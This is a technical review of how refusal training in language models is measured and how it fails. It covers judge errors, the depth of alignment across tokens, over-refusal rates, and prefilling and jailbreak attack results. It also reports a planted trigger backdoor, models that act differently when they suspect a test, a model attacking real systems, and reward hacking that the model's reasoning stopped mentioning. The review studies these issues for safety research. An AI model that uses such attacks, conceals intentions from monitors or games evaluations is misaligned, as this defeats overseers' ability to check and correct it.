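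The developer can fill the gap either by attaching a general refusal, written for some other prompt, to each dropped prompt, or by having the model try again several times with increasingly firm instructions. The second method reduced the drop set to 79 prompts, or 0.20%. After training on the resulting data, the model refused 84.75% of new political requests, up from 9.47%, but it also refused 74% of a set of harmless prompts that look alarming, up from 2%.

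López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either method produces a better final model than discarding the prompts. The important test would be to train models with and without the dropped prompts and compare them on new, similar requests. Until someone runs that test, a small drop set shows only that the training data are complete.

Their remedy for over-refusal resembles the matching harmless prompts in the coverage grid. They wrote pairs of requests on the same political subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. Adding the harmless halves of such pairs to a simpler version of the training data reduced refusals of new harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful counterparts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

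### Distance from the training examples

A grid can only find gaps between categories that someone has thought of. An alternative is to measure how far each test prompt is from the training data. A model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar prompts usually have similar lists. The distance between two prompts with embeddings a and b is often

d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

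which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each test prompt, the developer finds the smallest distance to any training example, groups prompts with similar distances, and compares H before and after training in each group.

In an invented example, H rises from 50% to 98% for prompts closer than 0.1, from 48% to 80% for those between 0.1 and 0.3, and from 45% to 49% for those further away. The training has barely affected prompts beyond 0.3. The change in H matters more than its final value, because distant prompts may have been harder or easier before training.

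In seminar slides from May 2026, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Paul Wang set out an experiment of this kind. It uses a public collection of more than 80,000 disguised requests. The training set is only 47 prompts, chosen because they have many close neighbours in the collection, and the test set is 2,999 prompts at varied distances. Wang plans to fine-tune three models on refusals and measure distance with each model's embeddings, reduced to fewer dimensions. Using so few training prompts should make it easier to see where the effect of the training fades.

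The filing-cabinet experiment by Xue and colleagues suggests that refusals, at least over-refusals, spread less to more distant prompts. They measured distance by rounds of rewording rather than by embeddings.

Embedding distance can miss gaps in coverage, because it depends on which differences the embedding captures. If the embedding mostly reflects subject matter, a question about fraud in the past tense will be very close to the same question in the present tense, and the developer will count the past-tense version as covered even if the training examples used only the present tense. Distance is therefore most useful inside the cells of a grid, where it can show, for example, that all the training examples for fraud are about credit cards.

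### Training on cases like the test

When a test exposes a weak cell, the obvious response is to train on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this. The test put a model in charge of tools in a fictional company and gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It tested the model's own conduct rather than whether it would refuse a user, but the weakness again came from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety data at the time of Claude 4 were ordinary chats in which no model acted on its own with tools.

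The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the test and showed the model behaving well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding more reasoning about ethics to the example answers lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of that data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test brought no improvement on separate automated audits, which look for misconduct in other situations, so a developer who had only the original test would have thought the problem was almost solved when it wasn't.

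Training on another dataset gave the same test result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the examples look much less like the test. The model trained on it also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. The answers also had to be good. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

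Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only showing it examples. They still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow weakness, such as one specific jailbreak. But once the developer has trained on a cell, its score is much weaker evidence about the untested cells.

A post from inside the same company seven months later is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains a research team's priorities and doesn't report a new experiment. It is compatible with the earlier account, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious data transferred badly and had to search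 for data that did better.

Training aimed at particular tests can also fix behavior outside them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including jailbreaks, by improving scores on several public tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several tests may have made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks of one.

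How far a dataset reaches also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A developer who reuses a safety dataset on a new model therefore has to measure the coverage grid again.

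## Measuring failures that are rare, misjudged or hidden from tests

Developers often fill a coverage grid by taking one answer per prompt and having an automatic judge label it. A model can do well on such a test and still fail in use because its failures are too rare to show up in one try, the judge mislabels them, or the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

### Two models with the same failure rate

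Suppose two models each fail in 1% of their answers to harmful requests. One is erratic and fails 1% of the time on every prompt. The other is patchy and always fails on 1% of prompts but never on the rest. With one answer per prompt, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 1%.

If a prompt has a failure rate of f and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

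1 − (1 − f)^k

After 100 tries per prompt, the erratic model has failed at least once on about 63% of prompts. The patchy model has failed on only 1%, because it had already failed on all of those prompts on the first try. Every other spread of failure rates that averages 1% gives a result between these two. The table also includes an invented mixed model, which fails half the time on 2% of prompts.

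| Model | Failures on one try | Failures that recur on a second try | Prompts with any failure in 100 tries | Prompts with 100 failures in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 1% | 1% | 63% | 0% |
| Patchy | 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Mixed | 1% | 50% | 2% | 0% |

Real models probably also fall between the extremes, since the self-mined hardness study found failure rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 100%.

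A developer can tell the erratic and patchy models apart without running every prompt 100 times. One try on each of 10,000 prompts produces about 100 failures for either model. If the developer reruns the prompts that failed, the patchy model fails on all of them again and the erratic model fails on about one.

The patchy model needs safe answers from another source for the prompts it fails on, because it produces none of its own for reinforcement learning to reward. Any language, topic or phrasing that the failed prompts share may also point to a gap in the training data.

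The erratic model fails on particular prompts only by chance, so collecting more prompts like them is no better than collecting prompts at random. Further training has to make the model's safe answers more reliable. It has to cut the failure rate on each prompt from 1% to 0.01% to bring the share of prompts with any failure in 100 tries down to 1%.

SFT does this slowly because, in the simplified formula for learning dynamics given earlier, the effect of a training step on a refusal is proportional to 1 − p, which is only 0.01 once the model refuses 99% of the time. But if the model only chooses between refusing and answering, the initial push from a DPO pair is equally strong whether the model refuses 50% or 99% of the time, and it weakens only as the margin grows. The developer can build the pairs from the model's own safe and harmful answers, although finding one harmful answer takes about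 100 tries per prompt.

### How failures accumulate over many tries

At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, worked out how the share of failed prompts grows when failure rates vary. Let P be the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely. The share of prompts with at least one failure in k tries is

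Π_k = 1 − E[P^k]

where E is the average over prompts. As k grows, P^k shrinks fastest for the least safe prompts, so after many tries the curve depends almost entirely on the safest ones. Halder and colleagues describe these with two numbers. The first, μ, sets the highest safe probability that any prompt approaches, which is e^(−μ). If μ is zero, some prompts are as good as perfectly safe. The second, ν, describes how rare such prompts are. The share of prompts within a small fraction ε of the highest safe probability is about c × ε^ν, where c is a constant, so a larger ν means fewer of them. It follows that for large k

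1 − Π_k ≈ c × Γ(ν + 1) × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

where Γ is the gamma function, a fixed number here.

When μ = 0, the k^(−ν) in the formula follows from a rough argument. After k tries, the prompts that have produced no failure are mostly those with a failure rate below about 1/k. These make up roughly c × (1/k)^ν of all prompts, which is proportional to k^(−ν).

The difference between the two factors is large. Suppose ν is 0.5 and 40% of prompts have no failure after 100 tries. If μ is zero, 20% still have none after 400 tries. If μ is 0.01, so that even the safest prompts fail about 1% of the time, only 1% of prompts have none after 400 tries. In the erratic model, μ is also 0.01 but ν is zero, and in the patchy model both are zero.

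Halder and colleagues found the slower, polynomial growth when they sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama and OLMo chat models. When they added text designed to defeat the safety training, growth could become exponential. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed this change clearly, but the curve for a stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to polynomial even under attack. The researchers attribute the difference to how strong the attack is relative to the safety training. They also derive both kinds of growth in a simplified model from statistical physics, in which an attack shifts probability towards clusters of unsafe answers.

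A developer could fit μ and ν before and after a safety fine-tune. Reducing μ to zero would mean that at least some prompts had become almost perfectly safe, which a falling average ASR doesn't show. However, no finite test can establish that μ is exactly zero. If the model failed 0.01% of the time on even the safest prompts, the exponential factor after 100 tries would be 0.99, far too close to 1 for the difference to be detected. But a service that receives millions of harmful requests would still fail on some of them.

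### Safe answers that the model can write but often doesn't

Researchers can also use repeated sampling to count the prompts for which the model writes at least one safe answer. Refusal training often fails on disguised requests, and Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this count in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* to investigate whether the model lacks the knowledge to recognise such requests as harmful or has the knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.

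The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no safety training, was fine-tuned on either 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful instructions or 5,000 harmful and 30,000 helpful ones. The resulting models were tested on plain harmful requests and on four kinds of disguised request that were absent from training. When the most likely token was chosen at every step, the models did well on the plain requests and poorly on the disguised ones.

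They then randomly sampled up to 128 answers per request and kept the safest, so a request counted as a successful attack only if every answer was harmful. With 128 answers, the attack success rate (ASR) was 60% lower on average than with the single most likely answer. It fell below 10% for two of the four kinds of disguise. The larger training set lowered it further, mainly for the other two kinds.

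Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the models have enough knowledge about safety but refusal training fails to draw it out consistently. The result suggests that most of these failures are unlike the patchy model's. But taking the best of 128 tries is a very lenient test. A model that fails on a prompt 95% of the time would fail all 128 tries only about 0.1% of the time, so it would almost always be counted as able to handle that prompt.

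The judge's mistakes also make the result look better. If a judge randomly labels 2% of harmful answers safe, a prompt on which the model always fails has a 92% chance of getting at least one "safe" label in 128 tries. Some of the answers correctly labeled safe may be irrelevant or confused rather than refusals, since random sampling makes such answers more common. Someone would have to read the selected answers to find out.

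Their remedy is to train the model to reason about a request before answering it. Another model writes the reasoning under a set of guidelines, and automatic judges keep only examples that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal. The researchers then delete the guidelines from the prompts, so the trained model has to reason this way without seeing them. In early trials, the model rated the safety of its own reasoning but often ignored the rating and answered anyway, so the researchers required the final answer to take the rating into account. They report that the finished method made models considerably more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

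### What the judge counts

Researchers judge replies in several ways. The simplest is refusal-phrase matching, where a program searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't". A refusal classifier is a model trained to recognise whether a reply declined the request, and a harm classifier is one trained to recognise harmful content. People can also label the replies. These methods can disagree even when each works perfectly, as these invented replies to a harmful request show.

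| Reply | Contains a listed phrase | Refuses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "That is something I will never assist with." | No | Yes | No |
| An apology followed by the harmful instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| An explanation of the dangers and where to get help | No | No | No |
| The single letter "C" | No | No | No |

Phrase matching takes little compute and gives reproducible results, but it can mislead in a safety fine-tune because the training changes the wording of refusals as well as their number. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts both before and after training. Before training, its refusals vary in wording and the phrase list catches 70% of them, so H is 63%. After SFT on stock refusals, the list catches them all and H rises to 90%, a 27-point gain that comes entirely from the change in wording.

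Classifiers can recognise unfamiliar wording, but they also make mistakes when a model's replies differ greatly from the classifier's training data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless data, such as school science questions and maths problems, and tested checkpoints on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections. A harm classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled the replies.

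The science questions were multiple choice, answered with a single letter. After training on them, the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a lone letter gives no help with an open question. At the checkpoint with the best science score, the measured rate of harmful replies had risen from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen-4B. Much of this increase probably reflected a loss of the ability to write ordinary answers rather than damage to the models' safety.

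A perfect harm classifier would have labelled those letters harmless and made the models look very safe, which would also be misleading. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always measuring whether replies are coherent as well as safe. They measured coherence by perplexity, which is high when another language model (here the much older GPT-2) gives the text a low probability. They also suggest rewriting the safety test to match the format of the training task, because a single letter can be a harmful answer when the question offers harmful options.

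In the same study, the results depended on whether the judge looked for refusals or harm. For models trained on general instructions, the researchers used both Llama Guard and a refusal classifier that other researchers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled pairs of prompts and replies. The share of replies classed as complying with the request was generally higher than the share classed as harmful. The researchers attribute the gap to safe answers that weren't refusals, like the fourth reply in the table. But both judges were automatic, so some of the gap may be harm that Llama Guard missed. The human labels in the Arabic study give the researchers' explanation some support, since many of the non-refusals there weren't harmful.

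For Llama-3.2-1B, the two judges' results even moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth epochs, the share of harmful replies fell while the share of compliant replies rose overall. Depending on which judge they used, a developer would have concluded either that training was making the model safer or that it was eroding refusals.

The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B produced fewer harmful replies than the original model on one collection of harmful prompts and more on another. Llama Guard judged the replies in both cases. Some prompts in a "harmful" set may also not be harmful. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort prompts by the user's apparent intent, and their own judgments matched its on 78 of 100 sampled prompts.

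### A plateau caused by the judge

A judge's errors can make training seem to have stopped working. Let t be the true share of harmful replies, d the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and a the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

measured = d × t + a × (1 − t)

Suppose the detection rate d is 90% and the false-alarm rate a is 3%. At a true failure rate of 2%, the measured rate is 4.7%, and most of the flagged replies are false alarms. If further training halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to 3.9%, and even a model with no failures would have a measured rate of 3%. On a learning curve this looks like a plateau, although the training is still removing failures.

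Repeated sampling increases the share of prompts with a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals at random, a model that never fails will seem to have failed at least once on 63% of prompts after 100 tries at each, just like the erratic model. Every flagged reply in such a test therefore needs a second check.

A developer can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

t = (measured − a) / (d − a)

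This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same across checkpoints, and the single-letter replies show that they may not. People can re-estimate a and d at each checkpoint by labeling replies, but a is much easier to estimate. In the example with a 2% true rate, 10,000 replies would contain 200 failures. The judge would flag 474 replies, 180 of them correctly, and people could read them all. The other 20 failures would be among the 9,526 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain only about one failure.

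### When a failure appears only outside the test

Better judging can't reveal a failure that never occurs during the test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) distinguishes observed alignment, which the usual evaluation reports, from audited alignment, which includes what a further search finds, and true alignment, which nobody measures directly. Suppose developers have found and fixed 95 failures, and five others remain unknown. Observed alignment is 100% because every known failure has been fixed. If an audit finds three of the other five, audited alignment is 95/98, or about 97%, while true alignment is 95%. An audit without false alarms can therefore overestimate true alignment but can't underestimate it.

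Canale also planted a hidden failure in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The behaviour appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour, but it survived in four of the five sizes when the training was done without knowledge of the trigger. Safety training can therefore leave a behaviour intact if none of the training prompts bring it out. This was a small pilot with a planted failure and two-choice questions, so it doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary refusal training.

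A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could misbehave only in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model itself misbehaves.

If the same were true of a refusal test, even a high H would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. For example, a model might refuse 98% of harmful test prompts and suspect a test on 96% of them. If all its failures were among the other 4%, it would refuse only half of the requests it takes to be real. But it could also get the same overall score by refusing 98% of the prompts in each group.

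We can't tell from the 96% figure which is closer to the truth, because a model can consider that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the difference in behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice Mythos made. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was 32% to 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

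A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5, an earlier Claude model, tried to attack real people's systems during a cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

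Both findings about Claude come from tests of a model's own conduct, usually with tools and a long task. Neither shows that a model refuses harmful requests more often when it suspects a test, and a single harmful question from a user may look just like a test prompt. A more direct check for refusals is to give the model the same harmful requests both as bare test questions and inside realistic conversations, with matching harmless requests in each setting. If H is much lower in the conversations while B is similar, the training has a gap in coverage, whether or not test recognition caused the difference.

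### When training changes the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often use another model to check it for signs of trouble. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the British institute's findings, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

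Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning. The run wasn't part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

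The drop in wording was misleading, as a rough calculation shows. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the number of unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run, Google kept the penalty from affecting the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

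The accident involved shortcuts on tasks, so it doesn't show that refusal training makes models conceal harmful intentions. Concealment also matters less when the harm would be in the reply itself, because a judge can read the reply directly. The risk is greater for a developer who penalises reasoning that leans towards helping with a harmful request and then uses the model's reasoning to check whether the training worked. Safety methods that train on written reasoning, such as the one from Wang, Qin and colleagues, teach the model what safe reasoning looks like. Safe-looking reasoning then becomes weaker evidence that the answer will be safe, so the developer still has to test the answers separately.

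## How far into an answer the training reaches

Most of the tests so far let the model write its answer from the first word, so they mainly measure how it begins. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal will do well on them, even if training has hardly changed what it would write after a bad start. A developer can check for this by comparing the trained model with the base model at every token of an answer.

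### Comparing two models token by token

Both models predict token k of a fixed answer y from the prompt x and the answer's first k − 1 tokens. The KL divergence at position k, summed over every token v in the vocabulary, is

KL(k) = Σ_v p_trained(v | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) × log[ p_trained(v | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}) ]

and it is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In an invented example, the only possible continuations are refusing and helping. At the first token, the base model refuses with a probability of 2% and the trained model with 95%, which gives a KL divergence of 3.52 nats. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities of switching to a refusal are 1% and 2%, and the KL divergence is only 0.004. The developer averages these values over many answers and plots them against position.

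If y is a refusal, the curve shows how much training changed the wording of refusals, and if y is a harmful answer, it shows how much training changed what the model does when its reply already contains that text.

KL divergence doesn't show whether training raised or lowered a probability. In the example, it would be almost as large at token 20 if training had lowered the probability of switching from 2% to 1%. To see the direction, the developer can use a signed measure, such as how far training lowered the log-probability of each token of a harmful answer.

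Much of the divergence may also have nothing to do with safety. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a training method in which one version of a model learns from another, and sorts the tokens on which the two versions differed strongly. Safety-relevant tokens made up 29.0% of these and accounted for 48.3% of the total KL divergence. The rest were mostly differences of style. *SAVeR²* (2026), on safety training for models that reason before they answer, plots the same curve for general prompts, which is a useful control. The trained model's curve was high on safety prompts and very low on general prompts. If both curves had been high, a general change of style would have been the likelier explanation.

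Position and wording are also easy to confuse, since a word like "Sure" may have a high average KL divergence only because it usually comes first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two by taking each token's average divergence and subtracting the average at the positions where that token appears.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this test well known in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using a jailbroken GPT-3.5's responses to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories as the fixed answers. In both pairs, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They called this shallow safety alignment. The chat versions had also been trained as general assistants, so safety training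 may not account for the whole difference.

A second experiment showed why a few tokens might be enough. Qi and colleagues gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
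| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal after its opening words. Training that only makes those opening words likely would therefore produce a model that looks safe.

The reverse experiment gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate was near zero with no supplied tokens, 42.1% with 5 and 57.0% with 40.

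A simple product explains how both results can hold for the same model:

P(harmful answer) = P(bad opening) × P(harmful continuation after a bad opening)

Suppose that before training, a model begins 50% of its answers with a bad opening and continues harmfully after 80% of those openings, so 40% of its answers are harmful. One fine-tune cuts the rate of bad openings to 0.1% and leaves the rate of harmful continuation at 80%. Another cuts the first rate to 10% and the second to 0.8%. Both models now give harmful answers 0.08% of the time, so an ordinary refusal test can't distinguish them. But after a bad opening, the first model is 100 times as likely as the second to continue harmfully. Someone who controls the software could insert such an opening, a disguised request could make one more likely, or the model could produce one by chance through random sampling.

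Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model almost always opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any bad openings to penalise.

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add what they call safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to write the harmful part. They also included ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to keep the rest of its behaviour stable.

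With 5 supplied tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. ASR also fell under attacks that the new data did not contain, from 36.5% to 18.4% when attackers added optimised text to the prompt and from 54.9% to 11.3% when they varied the sampling settings. The KL divergence at later positions rose as well, but Qi and colleagues point out that this alone would not have shown that the model was safer.

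### Why training might stop there

SFT includes every token of a refusal in the loss, so it isn't obvious why the effect should be concentrated at the start. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun.

1. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts its next token with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is small.
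2. A model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely affect it. If one lists how strongly each probability responds to each score, the squares of those numbers add up to less than 2ε.
3. The weights affect the probabilities only through the scores. If the scores respond to the weights by at most some constant C, the probabilities respond by at most C√(2ε).
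4. The SFT gradient for a token is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself, so it is at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). The gradient in DPO consists of similar terms.
5. The opening tokens are hard to predict, so this limit doesn't hold them back and they dominate the first update. That update leaves the later predictions nearly as they were, and the same reasoning then applies to the next one.

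If ε is 0.01, the limit in step 4 is about 0.14C, so the later tokens contribute little. But Lyu and colleagues also measured the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit in step 3 is C, which the probabilities could never exceed anyway, so we can learn almost nothing about real refusals from the theorem.

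Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would be acceptable. They treat the measurement as support for a weaker version of the idea.

It is less clear whether the softer version works. The push that SFT gives the correct token is again proportional to 1 − p, where p is now the token's current probability. In a refusal with 3 opening tokens at 2% and 37 later tokens at 50%, the opening tokens would get pushes of 0.98 each, or 2.9 in total, and the later tokens would get 0.5 each, or 18.5 in total. The larger push on the later tokens might still change behaviour less, because much of it would favour one wording over an equivalent one and would partly cancel out from one refusal to the next. The theorem doesn't cover that possibility.

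The theorem also caps the combined size of the updates, so the more steps the training takes, the smaller each step has to be. The conclusion that later positions barely move comes partly from this limit on how far the weights can move.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a different explanation, based on how much each position influences whether the answer is harmful. Young proves that the KL divergence at the optimum follows this influence. If the first 10 tokens settle whether an answer is harmful, token 30 doesn't affect the score, so training provides no signal to change it, however good the optimiser is. Young proposes penalising failures to recover, which gives every position a training signal.

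In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the weaker training of later tokens to their position. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because less text comes before them and because they affect all the predictions that follow. Later tokens affect only their own term in the loss, and the signal weakens as it passes through a long context.

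Under these accounts, a surprising token late in an answer should produce a large gradient if predictability matters, but a weak one if position does. The recovery examples come close to testing this, since they place an unexpected refusal as much as 100 tokens into an answer. The model learned from them with only 256 harmful requests. That result is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of position alone, but it doesn't distinguish between Lyu's account and Young's.

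### Base-favored tokens

Bach and colleagues also propose a way to find where learning is incomplete. At each position, they list the tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. They call these base-favored tokens and interpret them as preferences that safety training failed to remove. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words rather than anything harmful.

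In harmful contexts, Bach and colleagues counted about 45 such tokens at the earliest positions and 35 later. In harmless contexts, the counts were 30 and 25. The KL divergence on harmful prompts showed the familiar decline, from about 1.8 at the start to 0.5 later.

However, base-favored tokens can't be evidence of incomplete learning on their own, because any two different probability distributions produce them. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if training makes one token more likely, it must make others less likely by the same total amount. Suppose the base model gives a refusal's first word 2% and spreads the other 98% over 1,000 tokens. A perfectly trained model gives that word 100%. All 1,000 other tokens are then base-favored, although the model has nothing left to learn at this position.

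The counts don't fit the interpretation well either. They are highest at the start, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute high counts in the early tokens to competition between old and new preferences and those in later tokens to weak gradients, so they explain high counts by both strong and weak training. For this comparison they also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

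*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies what safety training taught by using the opposite list, the tokens that the safety-trained model favours more than the base model does. Any two models that differ will have both lists, so the same comparison can be used to argue either that learning succeeded or that it is unfinished.

The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Bach and colleagues changed how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose its tokens, without retraining it. At every step, they lowered the score of each base-favored token by

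penalty = α × (base score − trained score)

where α sets the strength. After a harmful opening of four tokens, ASR was 47.5% with ordinary decoding and 0.2% with the penalty. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by no more than about two points.

This works by exaggerating whatever training did. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the base model would switch to a refusal with a probability of 0.5% and the trained model with 2%. The KL divergence is only 0.013, and the trained model nearly always continues the harmful answer. With α at 3, the penalty triples the shift in log-odds and adds it to the trained model's log-odds, which raises the probability of refusing to about 58%. The experiment therefore suggests that training moved the later positions in the right direction but not far enough, which is a form of incomplete learning.

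This result doesn't show that the listed tokens caused the failure. A comparison with equally large penalties on other tokens would help establish whether they did. The KL divergence also rose, to between 6 and 10 nats, but a method that pushes the model away from the base model at every step is bound to raise it. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests.

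Bach and colleagues then built the penalty into training. With longer harmful openings, the attack success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 23.0% to 0.5%. Qi and colleagues reached 0.8% on that model with their recovery examples, which don't require a list of tokens.

### Harm that the model registers

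A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer represent the answer as harmful, or it may represent the harm internally without acting on it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this with much longer openings in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, gave another model the first part of each answer to continue, and searched that model's next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

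On the AdvBench prompts, supplying 25 tokens cut the refusal rate of several open models from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, dropping below 25% at 100 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The two were hard to separate using the activity at the last token the model had written. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a probe using the activity there was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. The separation became clearer further into the answer.

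Inserting the marker alone often made the model refuse, which is more informative than the probe result. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of prompts without the marker, and between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time with it. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. It is also unsurprising that an answer looks harmful after several hundred tokens, since the evidence is all in the text.

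The marker appears before every answer in refusal training, so the model may have learned to decide only at that point whether to refuse. Inserting the marker again gives the model another chance to decide, with the harmful text as extra evidence. If this is right, the model's distance from the marker matters more than the length of the answer.

The two measurements can also disagree. In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, inserting the marker was less effective, although the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. That model seems to have encoded which answers were harmful without reliably acting on that information.

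### Learned poorly or never taught

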